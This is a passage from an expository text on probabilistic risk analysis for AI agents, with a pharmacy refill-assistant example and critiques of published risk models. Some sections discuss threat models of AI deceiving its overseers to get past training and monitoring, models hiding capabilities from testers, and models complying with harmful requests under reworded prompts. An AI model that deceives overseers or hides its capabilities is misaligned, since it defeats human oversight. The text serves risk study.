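|---|---|---|---|
| D: draft wrong | 1 | 95% | 1 in 50 |
| C: second call misses | 1 | 95% | 1 in 5,000 |
| F: filter misses | 1 | 95% | 1 in 10,000 |
| R: unchecked route | 7 | 5% | 1 |

If the chain has money for only one improvement, the Fussell-Vesely column is the best guide. The filter again ranks above the route, and halving the errors in drafting or reviewing would help just as much as halving the filter's misses. This ranking does not need precise data, because the route would have to be 20 times as common to matter as much as the checked path. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that importances often differ by orders of magnitude, and that in many past analyses fewer than 20 per cent of the basic events accounted for more than 90 per cent of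 the top event's probability.

The last column matters more when someone could change the probabilities on purpose, as an attacker could by triggering the unchecked route every time. Requiring a pharmacist's signature on every order would add an event P, "the pharmacist misses the error", to both minimal cut sets. The set {R} would become {R, P}, so no single failure would be enough to cause the top event. An analyst can see this benefit without knowing how many errors pharmacists miss.

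The gates also help investigators identify the causes of an accident. Caltais and colleagues apply a formal theory of causation to fault trees and compare three definitions of a cause. Under two of them, if no event feeds more than one gate, the causes of an accident are exactly the events in the minimal cut sets that occurred in full. Suppose a wrong dose went out by the unchecked route. An investigator using the worst-case tree would find only one cause, the route, while one using the more realistic tree would also find the wrong draft. The worst-case convention can therefore leave out one of the two causes, even though it adds just one wrong dose to the yearly total.

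### The Reactor Safety Study

Fault trees became central to risk analysis with the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), in which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated the danger to the public from the country's power reactors. Its analysts could not base the estimate on past accidents, because no fuel had melted in some 200 reactor-years of commercial operation. They drew event trees, which start from an initial fault and follow what happens as each safety system works or fails. They then used fault trees to estimate the chance that each system would fail, using data on pumps, pipes and valves and on mistakes by operators and maintenance staff. They estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation, which meant a 1 in 200 chance of a meltdown each year across 100 reactors. They acknowledged that they could not prove they had considered every accident sequence.

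The agency's historian describes the criticism of the study in the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011). An outside committee praised the method but condemned some of the calculations and the executive summary, whose reassuring tone ignored the uncertainty in the estimates. The commission disavowed the summary. In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down after a small loss of coolant and errors by its operators. The study had identified both as significant contributors to the risk, and regulators gradually returned to the method. The accident supported the study's account of how a core could melt, but a single accident could hardly confirm or refute the study's figure of 1 in 20,000.

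### What a fault tree assumes

A standard fault tree allows each event only two states. For the refill assistant, D covers both a dose 15 per cent too high and one ten times too high. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 wrong drafts a year state at least double the right dose, and each check misses only 1 in 40 of those. A doubled dose then gets past both checks once in 40 years, so nearly all of the 20 wrong doses a year on the checked path are smaller errors. The two-state tree does not show this difference, which matters a great deal to patients. Some extensions allow more states. Ruijters and Stoelinga describe a two-pump system that fails if either pump stops or if both slow down, and in which one slow pump makes the other more likely to fail.

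The analyst must also choose the top event in advance, and the tree includes only what contributes to it. A filter that blocked every order would reduce F to zero and cut the total from 21 wrong doses a year to one, so it would seem excellent judged by this tree alone. The analyst needs a second tree for the hazard that patients run out of medicine. One extension combines a separate tree for each way the whole system can fail, but the analyst still has to name all those ways beforehand.

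A standard fault tree doesn't represent the order of events, so a block that arrives after the pharmacy has dispensed counts the same as one that arrives in time. Dynamic fault trees add gates for such cases. The output of a priority-AND gate occurs only if its inputs occur in a set order. A spare gate represents a backup that takes over when the main component fails, such as a second model provider. A functional dependency gate represents one event that triggers several others, such as a provider outage that stops both the drafting call and the reviewing call. These gates make the calculation harder, because the number of situations to track can grow very quickly.

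The assumption that events are independent causes the largest errors when it is wrong. Ruijters and Stoelinga illustrate this with an AND gate whose two inputs are the same event, with a probability of 0.1. The output also has a probability of 0.1, but an analyst who treats the inputs as independent multiplies their probabilities and gets 0.01.

If the analyst knows the shared cause, a standard tree can include it. Suppose the reviewing call uses the filter's table of permitted doses, and for 1 request in 100 the table is out of date, with errors that make both checks pass any draft. The analyst adds the outdated table as one event that feeds both checks, and lowers their separate miss rates so that their overall rates stay at 1 in 10 and 1 in 5. The total then rises from 21 wrong doses a year to 28, even though neither check misses more often overall. For shared causes that analysts can't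 identify, engineers use an estimate such as the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that also affect its backups.

Independence is especially doubtful for language models. According to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), an agent that receives a flawed result from another agent typically accepts it and builds on it, whereas a human colleague might question it. If the reviewing call's input includes the drafting call's explanation along with the dose, the reviewing call may accept the same mistake. C would then be more likely for drafts whose errors look plausible.

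Dai (2025), in *Bayesian Validation Based Fault Tree Analysis for Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, raises similar objections to fault trees for self-driving cars, whose cameras can miss an object in bad weather even when no part is broken. To address this, Dai converts the tree into a Bayesian network, in which the probability of one event can depend on others. Morozov, Fabarisov and Vock (2026), in *Risk and Reliability Evaluation of Future Industrial Automation Systems*, reviewed 95 papers and found it unclear whether existing methods can capture the complex failures of AI-driven industrial systems.

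### A probability of 1 in 8 for losing control of AI

A June 2026 preprint uses fault-tree arithmetic to estimate the probability that humans will lose control of advanced AI by 2070, which it puts at 12.8 per cent. Six threats lead to this top event, including an AI that repeatedly improves itself, an AI that deceives its overseers, and people who turn a well-behaved AI into a weapon. Each threat has two or three barriers against it. The preprint gives the deceptive AI a probability of 0.2 and its three barriers (training the AI to accept correction, monitoring it, and alignment techniques that keep working as AI becomes more capable) failure probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.45. The product of these four numbers is 0.027. Each threat forms a minimal cut set with the failures of its barriers, and the central values for all six sets add up to 12.4 per cent.

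To represent uncertainty, the preprint gives each of the 23 inputs a range, such as 0.15 to 0.3 for the threat of deception, and uses a Monte Carlo simulation. Each of the 1,000 runs draws a random value from every range and calculates the probability of the top event. The middle 90 per cent of the results lie between 11.3 and 14.4 per cent. The preprint treats this narrow interval as a sign that the model is robust under its assumptions.

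The interval measures how much the total varies when the computer draws each guess independently. High draws for some inputs tend to offset low draws for others, so most of the variation cancels out. Experts' mistakes may not cancel in this way, because someone who is too hopeful about one barrier is probably too hopeful about several. The same tree gives about 4 per cent if every input takes the lowest value in its range, and about 30 per cent if every input takes the highest. In the preprint's own sensitivity test, changing only the probabilities of the six threats moves the result from 8.2 to 17.9 per cent, a range that extends well beyond the interval. Dividing the threats into sixty smaller ones, with ranges just as wide in proportion, would narrow the interval further without adding any information about AI.

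The ranges are guesses too. For many of the barriers, according to the preprint's appendix, no source states the range, so the preprint infers it from more general remarks. One expert survey that the preprint cites suggests a range of 10 to 80 per cent for loss of control over superintelligent systems. The Reactor Safety Study drew on records of real pumps and valves, yet it put the uncertainty in its accident probabilities at a factor of five in either direction. The preprint's interval extends only about an eighth of the estimate either way.

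The preprint makes an even bigger assumption in treating the barriers as independent. An AI that can deceive its overseers might use the same deception to get through both training and monitoring. If the barriers on each path failed together as often as their individual rates allow, the preprint's central values would give about 38 per cent. The preprint acknowledges that it may underestimate the risk by leaving out such correlations, but its interval does not account for them. Its assumption that no two threats occur together matters much less, since treating the threats as independent would lower the 12.4 per cent only to 11.8.

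The tree is more useful for finding where people disagree than for its total. For example, the preprint assumes that international agreements on AI would fail 55 per cent of the time. A reader who expects them to fail 90 per cent of the time can change that one number and get a total of about 15 per cent, which is outside the interval. But a reader who rejects the list of threats, or thinks control could be lost gradually, can't express that disagreement by changing a probability.

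Monte Carlo simulation does not change this, because every run puts new numbers through the same gates. Better data on the refill assistant would likewise change the tree's probabilities but not its gates. A fault tree is Boolean in structure and probabilistic only in its inputs, which is why Stamatelatos and colleagues call it a qualitative model that analysts can evaluate quantitatively.

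## Carrying probabilities through the whole system

In the refill assistant's fault tree, "the filter misses the error" is one event with one probability, whatever the error is. Probabilistic risk propagation lets that probability vary with the kind of error, earlier events in the run, or how much the developers know. Engineers do this with event trees, Bayesian networks, Markov chains and Monte Carlo simulation, often in combination.

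### Event trees and the kind of error

An event tree starts from one initiating event and branches wherever things could turn out differently. The analyst supplies the frequency of the initiating event and a probability for each branch, given the events before it. Multiplying these values along a path gives the path's frequency. Because every path has its own outcome, one tree can cover overdoses, delays and errors that someone caught in time, whereas a fault tree explains a single top event.

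Suppose the developers return to their test of planted errors. They planted 100, and the second call missed 10. In 80 of them the dose lay outside the filter's permitted range, and the call missed four of those, or 5 per cent. In the other 20 the dose was wrong for the patient but inside the range, and the call missed six, or 30 per cent. The filter always catches an error outside the range and never catches one inside it. If real errors occur in the same proportions, the average miss rates are still 1 in 10 for the call and 1 in 5 for the filter. Starting from 1,000 wrong drafts a year, the event tree has four paths:

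| Kind of error | Second call | Filter | Outcome | Times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the range | Catches it (95%) | Not needed | Order stopped | 760 |
| Outside the range | Misses it (5%) | Catches it | Order stopped | 40 |
| Inside the range | Catches it (70%) | Not needed | Order stopped | 140 |
| Inside the range | Misses it (30%) | Misses it | Wrong dose sent | 60 |

The checked path therefore delivers 60 wrong doses a year, three times the fault tree's figure of 20. The fault tree multiplied two averages, but both checks do worst on the same errors, so the averages have to come after the multiplication:

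0.8 × 0.05 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.30 × 1 = 0.06, compared with 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02

The difference of 0.04 is the covariance of the two miss rates across kinds of error, which can't be calculated from their averages alone. An analyst could also get 60 from a fault tree by splitting "the draft states a wrong dose" into two basic events with separate miss rates, but would first have to suspect that the kind of error matters.

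The distinction also changes which improvements are worth paying for. Suppose a supplier offers a new reviewing model that catches every error outside the range and misses 40 per cent of those inside it. Its average miss rate is 8 per cent, compared with the present 10, so the original fault tree would predict a fall from 20 wrong doses a year to 16. The event tree predicts a rise from 60 to 80, because the new model is better only at catching errors that the filter would stop anyway.

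### Bayesian networks

Event trees grow quickly, since every branch repeats whatever follows it. A Bayesian network stores the same dependencies more compactly. It is a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those that depend on it directly, and the arrows may not form a loop. The nodes with arrows into a given node are its parents. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' states, and the probability of any complete set of states is the product of the matching entries:

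P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(Xᵢ | Pa(Xᵢ))

where Pa(Xᵢ) stands for the parents of Xᵢ. For a wrong draft, let T be the kind of error, C whether the second call misses it, F whether the filter misses it, and W whether the wrong dose goes out. Arrows run from T to C and F, and from C and F to W, so

P(T, C, F, W) = P(T) × P(C | T) × P(F | T) × P(W | C, F)

The table for W is an ordinary AND gate. C and F are independent for a given kind of error, but not across all errors. The filter misses 20 per cent of wrong doses overall and 60 per cent of those that the second call misses.

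The calculation can also run backwards, from evidence to causes. Before any checks, a wrong draft has a 20 per cent chance of having a dose inside the permitted range. If an auditor learns that the second call missed the error, the chance rises to 60 per cent (0.06 divided by 0.10). If the wrong dose also got past the filter, it is certain to be inside the range. A developer who collects the assistant's past mistakes for training should therefore expect a very different mixture of errors from the one the drafting call produces.

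Custers and Aslansefat (2026), in *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks*, built a Bayesian network for a team of agents that prepare insurance data, fit a pricing model, review the work and explain the result. They estimated each agent's chance of success from the probabilities its language model assigned to the words it wrote, calibrated on earlier runs. The last node is almost an AND gate, giving the workflow a 99 per cent chance of success if the modelling, review and explanation all succeeded, and 1 per cent otherwise. In one example, most steps had a chance of success near 80 per cent, and the whole workflow had a 55 per cent chance.

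The fall from 80 to 55 follows from the arithmetic, but the inputs are more doubtful. When Custers and Aslansefat gave the agents 20 deliberately damaged datasets, the pricing models' prediction errors grew by about a fifth, but the network's average certainty hardly changed. With Llama 2, the oldest of the three language models they tested, it stayed at 73 per cent. Llama 2 produced the highest certainty of the three but missed more than half of the damaged datasets. A network can carry confidence through a workflow correctly and still report high certainty when the agents are confident but wrong.

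### Three models and a vote

A single number at each node also doesn't show how little testing it may be based on. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) instead puts a range at each node, and uses the network to examine the common belief that several models together are more reliable than one.

Their agents look up a chemical on the European Chemicals Agency's website and return its official hazard statements. The test covered the agent that reads the page, using saved copies. The researchers ran nine substances ten times each on three models, GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and the small Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Three of the 270 calls were lost to server errors. An answer had to match the agency's list exactly to count as correct. No model failed on the two substances with a single hazard statement. On the seven with several statements, GPT-5-mini failed in none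 of 70 runs, Gemini in 7 of 69 and Qwen in 30 of 70.

Tunctürk and colleagues used an interval method developed for single models to turn these counts into ranges. They assumed an operational profile in which 80 per cent of requests concern substances with several statements, and then carried the ranges through a network in which the three models vote on each statement.

| Arrangement | Failure rate per request |
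|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0.05–3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash alone | 8.2–12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone | 33.9–37.7% |
| Vote of all three, calculated from the separate models | 3.6–6.2% |
| Vote of all three, estimated from the voted answers | 1.2–5.0% |

The vote was much safer than either weaker model but no better than the best one, because the weaker two can outvote GPT-5-mini, which almost never fails. On substances with several statements, those two should both fail about 4 per cent of the time (10 per cent of 43 per cent). A vote among three models that each failed independently on 5 per cent of requests would do far better, since at least two would fail on the same request only 0.7 per cent of the time. A designer who already has one strong model gains little by adding weak ones with equal votes.

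The software that counts the votes can fail too, for instance by mishandling an answer. If it does so with probability θ_V, and Φ is the probability that at least two models fail, the system's failure rate is

θ_sys = θ_V + (1 − θ_V) × Φ

so no number of extra models can bring the total below θ_V. The main results assume a voter that fails once in 1,000 requests, which hardly matters. With a voter that fails on 5 per cent of requests, the vote's range becomes 8.3 to 10.8 per cent, and its lower end is no better than Gemini's alone. A term for failures with a shared cause had a smaller effect.

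In the actual runs, the vote corrected 36 of the 37 individual failures. The exception, which was the vote's only failure in the experiment, concerned acetone. A server error had removed Gemini's answer, which left two models that had to agree, and one of them had omitted a statement. The network had no branch for two voters, so better estimates for its existing nodes would not have revealed this problem.

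The ranges are less reliable than they look. They reflect the choice of starting assumptions, leave out sampling error, and are calculated as if every call were separate evidence, although all seven of Gemini's failures came from the same substance. The experiment contains anywhere from nine to 267 observations, depending on how they are counted. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted substances instead of calls, the range widened to 0.4 to 33.5 per cent for GPT-5-mini and 4.8 to 40.7 per cent for the vote, so the data can't establish which is better. The nine substances were chosen ad hoc, the operational profile was assumed, and the models may have memorised the public classifications during training. The percentages could easily change with nine other chemicals, although the arithmetic about weak voters doesn't depend on the sample.

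### Long chains of steps

An agent's task is often a sequence of steps that must all succeed. If pᵢ is the probability that step i succeeds given that the earlier ones did, then

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

An agent with a 99 per cent chance of success at every step completes 61 per cent of 50-step tasks and 37 per cent of 100-step tasks. To use this calculation for planning, a developer needs to know whether the chance of failure at each step stays the same throughout the task.

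Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that it roughly does. The evidence came from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), in which the research organisation METR related agents' success to the time that people need for the same tasks. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time, its success rate on a task of length t is

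S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is its half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task then squares the probability of success. An agent with a half-life of one hour would manage 80 per cent success on tasks of up to about 19 minutes, and 99 per cent only on tasks of less than a minute. Ord took the fit as a sign that long tasks consist of many parts, any of which can sink the whole, and that agents recover poorly from their mistakes.

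A constant failure rate fitted METR's data only loosely from the start. It implies that the 80 per cent length is about a third of the 50 per cent length, but METR found it to be between a sixth and a quarter. Ord checked the prediction against only one AI model, whose 80 per cent length was 15 minutes and 50 per cent length was 59 minutes, and judged the gap to be within the noise. Zhao (2026) recounts in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that by 2026 Ord had changed his mind and concluded that an agent's failure rate falls as the task proceeds.

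Zhao argues that the curve can't support that conclusion either. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of four hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and that the failure rate within each task is constant. An agent then succeeds on 55 per cent of one-hour tasks and 38 per cent of two-hour tasks. If the overall failure rate were constant, the two-hour figure would be the square of the one-hour figure, or only 30 per cent. The rate therefore appears to fall with time, but only because the easy tasks make up most of the successes. Zhao proves that the usual curves are equally consistent with a failure rate that rises within each task. Running each task several times helps to separate these cases, because differences in difficulty make runs of the same task succeed or fail together. Another group applied this method to METR's data and found rising failure rates.

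Even that correction assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this assumption in four experiments with two open models, using an artificial task in which a program could check every step. The models were less accurate on the same first steps when they were asked for twice as many steps in total. The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists that the models had to consult. If this carries over to practical work, a developer who measures 99.9 per cent success on single refill requests can't raise that number to the power of 200 to predict an agent's success rate on 200 requests given as one task.

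*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) gives the simple formula more support. Across 10,664 step-by-step test runs, a constant chance of failure per step described the decline better than a straight line or a threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. The comparison didn't include a gradually changing rate, so it doesn't rule one out. In the remaining eight combinations, strong models stayed nearly perfect up to a certain length and then failed abruptly. Short tests would give no warning of such a failure, and a fitted half-life would misestimate the length at which it occurs.

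### Markov chains and second attempts

The series formula stops at the first failure, but an agent whose order is blocked can usually try again. A Markov chain can represent this. The analyst lists the states that the system can be in and gives the probability of moving from each state to every other, on the assumption that the next move depends only on the present state. Some states, such as "wrong dose dispensed", are absorbing, which means that the system never leaves them. If the matrix Q holds the probabilities of moving among the other states and R the probabilities of moving from them into absorbing ones, the chances of ending in each absorbing state are

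B = (I − Q)⁻¹ R

where I is the identity matrix.

Suppose that when either check blocks an order, the agent drafts it again, and that after three blocked drafts the order goes to a pharmacist. If wrong doses arise by chance in the sampling, the second draft is almost always right and the total stays at about 60 a year. But the same patients may get the same error every time, as with the drug sold in two strengths. The new draft is then wrong in the same way, and the second call gets another opportunity to miss it. If that call's misses are themselves a matter of chance, an error inside the permitted range gets through within three attempts with probability

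1 − 0.7³ = 0.66

and 131 of the 200 such errors reach patients each year. With no limit on attempts, the formula for B gives 0.3 / (1 − 0.7) = 1, so all 200 do. A retry rule that looks harmless, or even like an extra safeguard, can more than triple the number of wrong doses.

Custers and Aslansefat's network would not show this, because they enter only the final accepted output of each stage and leave out revisions. The Markov chain allows loops, but the probability of each next state depends only on the present one, so the analyst must define separate states for first, second and third drafts, and for each kind of error within them. Each such detail multiplies the number of states.

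Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, use a Markov chain that runs in continuous time, with rates of movement in place of probabilities per step, to measure how much a set of controls helps. An agent under attack can be safe, compromised, detected, contained, recovered or in a catastrophic state that it never leaves. The effectiveness K of the controls on a given failure path is the probability of catastrophe within a chosen period without them, divided by the probability with them. The risk score is then

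Risk = (F × R × E × S × A) / K

where F is the frequency of the threat, R how easily it can reach the system, E how easily an attacker can exploit the weakness, S the severity of the final consequence and A the extent to which the damage spreads. A separate penalty covers time spent in a degraded state that nobody can observe.

In one example, a warehouse robot receives corrupted sensor data and may hit someone within 0.75 seconds. The controls reduce the probability of catastrophe from about 77 per cent to 51 per cent, which gives K = 1.53 and a score of 2,563,283. A bank's loan-processing agent scores 966,412. In 5,000 simulated runs with uncertain parameters, the robot's average score was close to the original, but the 95th percentile was 6.8 million. Karim and colleagues state that they have not calibrated the scores to money or physical harm and that readers should use them only for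 comparisons.

The score seems safest for comparisons within a single system. Weakening one control at a time showed that the robot depends most on fast detection and response, and the bank's agent on detection, which could help an engineer decide what to reinforce. Comparisons between systems are harder to defend. Only the ratio of the two catastrophe probabilities enters the score, so controls that reduce the probability from 80 per cent to 40 per cent get the same K as controls that reduce it from two in a million to one in a million. The analyst has to express the rest of the difference through the other five factors, which Karim and colleagues treat as independent and would like to replace with measured values.

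### Monte Carlo simulation

All the calculations so far use a fixed value for each probability. A Monte Carlo simulation, like the one behind the loss-of-control estimate, draws new values in each run from distributions the analyst supplies, and so produces a distribution of results.

The refill assistant's 60 wrong doses a year depend on the second call's 30 per cent miss rate for errors inside the range, and that rate rests on six misses among 20 planted errors. If the developers considered all miss rates equally likely before the test, a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, describes their beliefs about the rate afterwards. The middle 90 per cent of the distribution runs from 17 to 49 per cent. With 200 such errors a year, the simulation returns between 34 and 97 wrong doses in nine runs out of ten. One uncertain number doesn't need a simulation, but a model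 with twenty of them and a few loops does. Running the simulation a million times gives the limits of the range more exactly, but narrowing the range takes more planted errors.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, combine event trees, a Bayesian network and Monte Carlo simulation to estimate how much AI adds to large-scale dangers, with cyberattacks as their test case. Their method has six steps:

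1. Choose scenarios. Kinds of attacker, target and method give 560 combinations for cyberattacks, from which the analysts keep a representative few.
2. Divide each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success at each step and the damage.
3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI, mostly from historical cases.
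4. Pick indicators of what an AI model can do, in practice benchmark tests.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Carry the estimates through the network to a distribution of yearly harm.

For the sixth step, the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the probability that at least one of several independent paths succeeds is 1 − ∏ₖ(1 − Pₖ). If an attacker could get in by deceiving an employee with probability 0.2 or through a software flaw with probability 0.1, the chance that at least one works is 0.28. Murray and colleagues prefer Bayesian networks to plain trees because several steps may depend on one cause, such as the attacker's skill. They also prefer them to Markov models, which need many rates that nobody has observed.

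Each run of the simulation draws all its values from the same expert. A pessimist's estimates therefore stay together, and one expert's errors can't cancel out as they did in the loss-of-control fault tree, which used 23 separate guesses. This is an improvement, but it doesn't correct mistakes that all the experts share. For example, Murray and colleagues note that if testers fail to bring out what an AI model can do, or the model hides it, every estimate based on the benchmarks will be too low.

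The resulting distribution is also narrower than the range of what might happen in a year, because it covers the experts' uncertainty about average values but not the variation from year to year. An attack that causes $1 billion of damage once in ten years averages $100 million a year, but no single year has that amount of damage. Murray and colleagues accept that they probably underestimate the total where a few extreme events dominate, and recommend modelling those separately. They also set to zero the term that would normally represent unlisted routes to harm. As a small check on the process, they showed a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and the expert objected to all three. This suggests that an expert can recognise a bad estimate, at least in a field with a long record of attacks.

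### Bands in place of distributions

Where there is no such record, a precise distribution may claim too much. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, ask assessors for broad bands instead. Likelihood has nine levels, from odds of between 1 in 1 and 1 in 10 down to less than one in a trillion, and severity has six, from marginal harm to global catastrophe. A fixed table converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. Assessors work forwards from what an AI system can do, with event trees, and backwards from possible harms, with fault trees. They then estimate the steps one at a time, for example as

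P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability) × P(harm | misuse)

and record the reasons for every estimate. If a team disagrees, its members compare their assumptions and keep the highest estimate that survives the discussion. The summary for each part of the system reports the highest risk level among its scenarios.

Bands make the uncertainty visible, but they don't stop it from growing when steps are multiplied. If an assessor knows each of three steps only to within a factor of ten, the product is uncertain by a factor of 1,000. Reporting the maximum keeps an average from hiding a grave scenario, but it also makes twenty scenarios at level 6 look no worse than one. Since likelihood refers to a fixed period, such as a year, the bands separate rare events much better than common ones. Whether the refill assistant sends out 20 or 60 wrong doses a year, it is practically certain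 to send out at least one, so the likelihood level is the same and any difference has to appear in the severity.

Wisakanto and colleagues intended the method for unprecedented dangers, where an order of magnitude may be the best possible estimate. The project's website lists among the framework's limitations that the probabilities are subjective, that the ready-made examples may anchor assessors' thinking, that the method may miss unforeseen risks, and that a thorough assessment takes a lot of expert time.

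### How much detail a model can bear

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance discussed these methods. They found no agreement on which formalism suits which kind of AI risk, so two teams studying the same danger may produce results that are hard to compare.

Bayesian networks have the most obvious appeal, but their tables grow exponentially with the number of parents. A node with three yes-or-no parents needs eight rows, and one with ten needs 1,024, most of which neither tests nor experts can fill with any confidence. Standard networks also exclude feedback loops, so they can't represent the assistant's redrafting unless the analyst unrolls it into separate attempts. This restriction is serious for attacks in which each side reacts to the other for days.

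Most current models assume that their parameters are independent, which avoids some of the work. Jackson and colleagues consider this rarely justified, since an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it evade detection. But n parameters have n(n − 1)/2 possible pairwise correlations, so five parameters have 10 and ten have 45. Estimates of these correlations can be so uncertain that including them makes the model worse. The workshop's participants therefore saw merit in simpler models, and in using several at once. Two models may give very different estimates of the expected damage and still rank the same safeguards in the same order, which is often all that a decision requires.

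For the refill assistant, separating errors inside the permitted range from those outside it tripled the estimate, and 100 planted errors were enough to reveal this. The developers might reasonably divide the errors by ten classes of drug as well, in case there are other differences within the averages. That would make 20 combinations with an average of five planted errors each. If the second call missed 45 per cent of the errors in a combination with five planted errors, it would still have about a one in twenty chance of catching all five.

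## Behaviours too rare to appear in tests

A reviewing call that catches all five planted errors may still miss 45 per cent of such errors in use. The same calculation works for a test of any length and shows the limit of what developers can learn from a test with no failures.

### The rule of three

Suppose the developers draw *n* requests at random from the operational profile, and the assistant handles every one correctly. If its failure rate per request is *p*, the chance of such a clean test is

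(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

Statisticians usually reject any value of *p* that would have made the result less than 5 per cent likely. Setting e^(−np) to 0.05 gives np = ln 20, or 2.996, so with 95 per cent confidence

p < 3/n

If a test of n requests produces no failures, the rule of three puts the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate at about 3/n. A test of 3,000 requests with no failures therefore bounds the rate at about 1 in 1,000, and a bound of 1 in a million takes about 3 million requests with no failures. The 95 per cent means that if the rate were above the bound, at least 95 per cent of such tests would produce a failure. It is not the probability that the rate is below the bound, which also depends on what the developers had reason to believe before the test.

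Suppose again that none of 100,000 trial requests takes the route that skips both checks. The developers can then conclude only that the route's rate is below 3 in 100,000, which allows up to 30 unchecked orders a year when the true figure is one. Lowering the bound to one a year would require three years' worth of requests, or 3 million, with no unchecked orders. At a true rate of 1 in a million, a test of that size has a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one unchecked order, and a single one raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of requests. To have even a 50 per cent chance of passing, the assistant would need a true rate of about 1 in 4.3 million, well below the rate the test is meant to establish.

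Developers can test software faster than a valve, since they can run many copies at once and get through 3 million requests quickly. Judging the results may take much longer. A program can check the logs to confirm that both approvals came before each order, but only a pharmacist can reliably recognise a wrong dose. At one minute per draft, checking 3 million drafts would take 50,000 hours. Developers must also restart the count whenever they change the model or the prompt, unless they have another reason to think the new version is at least as good.

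### Why testing cannot establish very high reliability

Aircraft engineers faced a more severe form of this problem. For failures that could bring down an airliner, the usual target is about one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this target would take 3 billion test hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years on a single test rig. In 1993, Butler and Finelli concluded that no practical amount of testing could show that software meets such a target. They argued that running several separately written versions side by side does not solve the problem, because nobody can show that the versions fail independently at such low rates.

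Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by asking what a clean record should lead someone to expect. If an observer starts with no strong opinion and watches a program run for some time without failing, the odds that it will run equally long again are only about even. For a system that handles separate requests, an analyst who considers all failure rates equally likely before the test can use the formula

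P(next N requests are clean | n clean so far) = (n + 1) / (n + N + 1)

After 100,000 clean trials, the formula therefore gives the refill assistant a 9 per cent chance of handling next year's million requests without an unchecked order. At the true rate of 1 in a million, the chance is 37 per cent. The formula is too pessimistic here, but the analyst could not have justified a better estimate from the test results.

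Other evidence can justify a more favourable starting opinion. An engineer who has confirmed from the pharmacy's code that it rejects any order without both approvals might reasonably put most of the probability on a rate of zero. The engineer's confidence then comes mainly from the design, and the clean test adds little to it.

### Two systems with the same failure rate

The rule of three applies to independent requests, and testers can easily overcount them. Suppose two systems each fail on 1 request in 10,000 on average. In the first, every request has that same chance of failing. In the second, 1 request in 10,000 always fails and the rest never do. A tester picks 1,000 prompts and runs each 100 times.

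The first system produces about 10 failures in the 100,000 runs. The second has a 90 per cent chance of producing none, because the tester has probably not picked one of the bad prompts. If the sample contains exactly one, the system fails on all 100 runs of that prompt. A tester who sees no failures and divides 3 by the number of runs will report an upper bound of 3 in 100,000, which is below the second system's true rate. Only the 1,000 different prompts count as independent evidence about this system, so the correct bound is 3 in 1,000.

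If q(x) is the probability of failure on request *x*, *m* is the number of requests and *k* the number of runs of each, the variance of the estimated failure rate is

Var(p̂) = Varₓ(q)/m + Eₓ[q(1 − q)]/(mk)

Repeated runs reduce only the second term. The standard deviation of the estimate is about a third of the failure rate for the first system and more than three times the failure rate for the second. Testing 100,000 different prompts once each would estimate the failure rate equally well for both systems, but would not distinguish between them. A sensible plan is to spend most of the budget on new prompts and rerun only those that fail.

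Some models have a small probability of failing on many prompts that look safe when each is run only once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 requests that a model should refuse. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next word, it complied with 1.6 per cent of the requests. Over 10,000 random samples per request, it complied at least once with 74 per cent of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

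That probability also varied greatly with the wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each of 309 requests in 25 ways that were not meant to trick anyone. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of complying was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28 per cent with the worst rewrite. A patient who asks for the same refill in different words may also face a different risk, so a tester who uses only one wording per drug has tested much less than the list of drugs suggests.

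### Forecasting failures from near misses

A test records a request with a failure probability of 1 in 10 and one with a probability of 1 in 10 billion in the same way if neither happens to fail. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this neglected difference. They estimate q(x) for each query in a small evaluation set, study how the highest values grow as the set grows, and extend the trend to the number of queries expected in use. They define three deployment risks:

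- The worst-query risk is the highest q(x) among the *n* queries that arrive.
- The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose q(x) exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5.
- The aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each query once.

If the answers are independent, the aggregate risk is

1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − q(xᵢ)), i = 1, …, n

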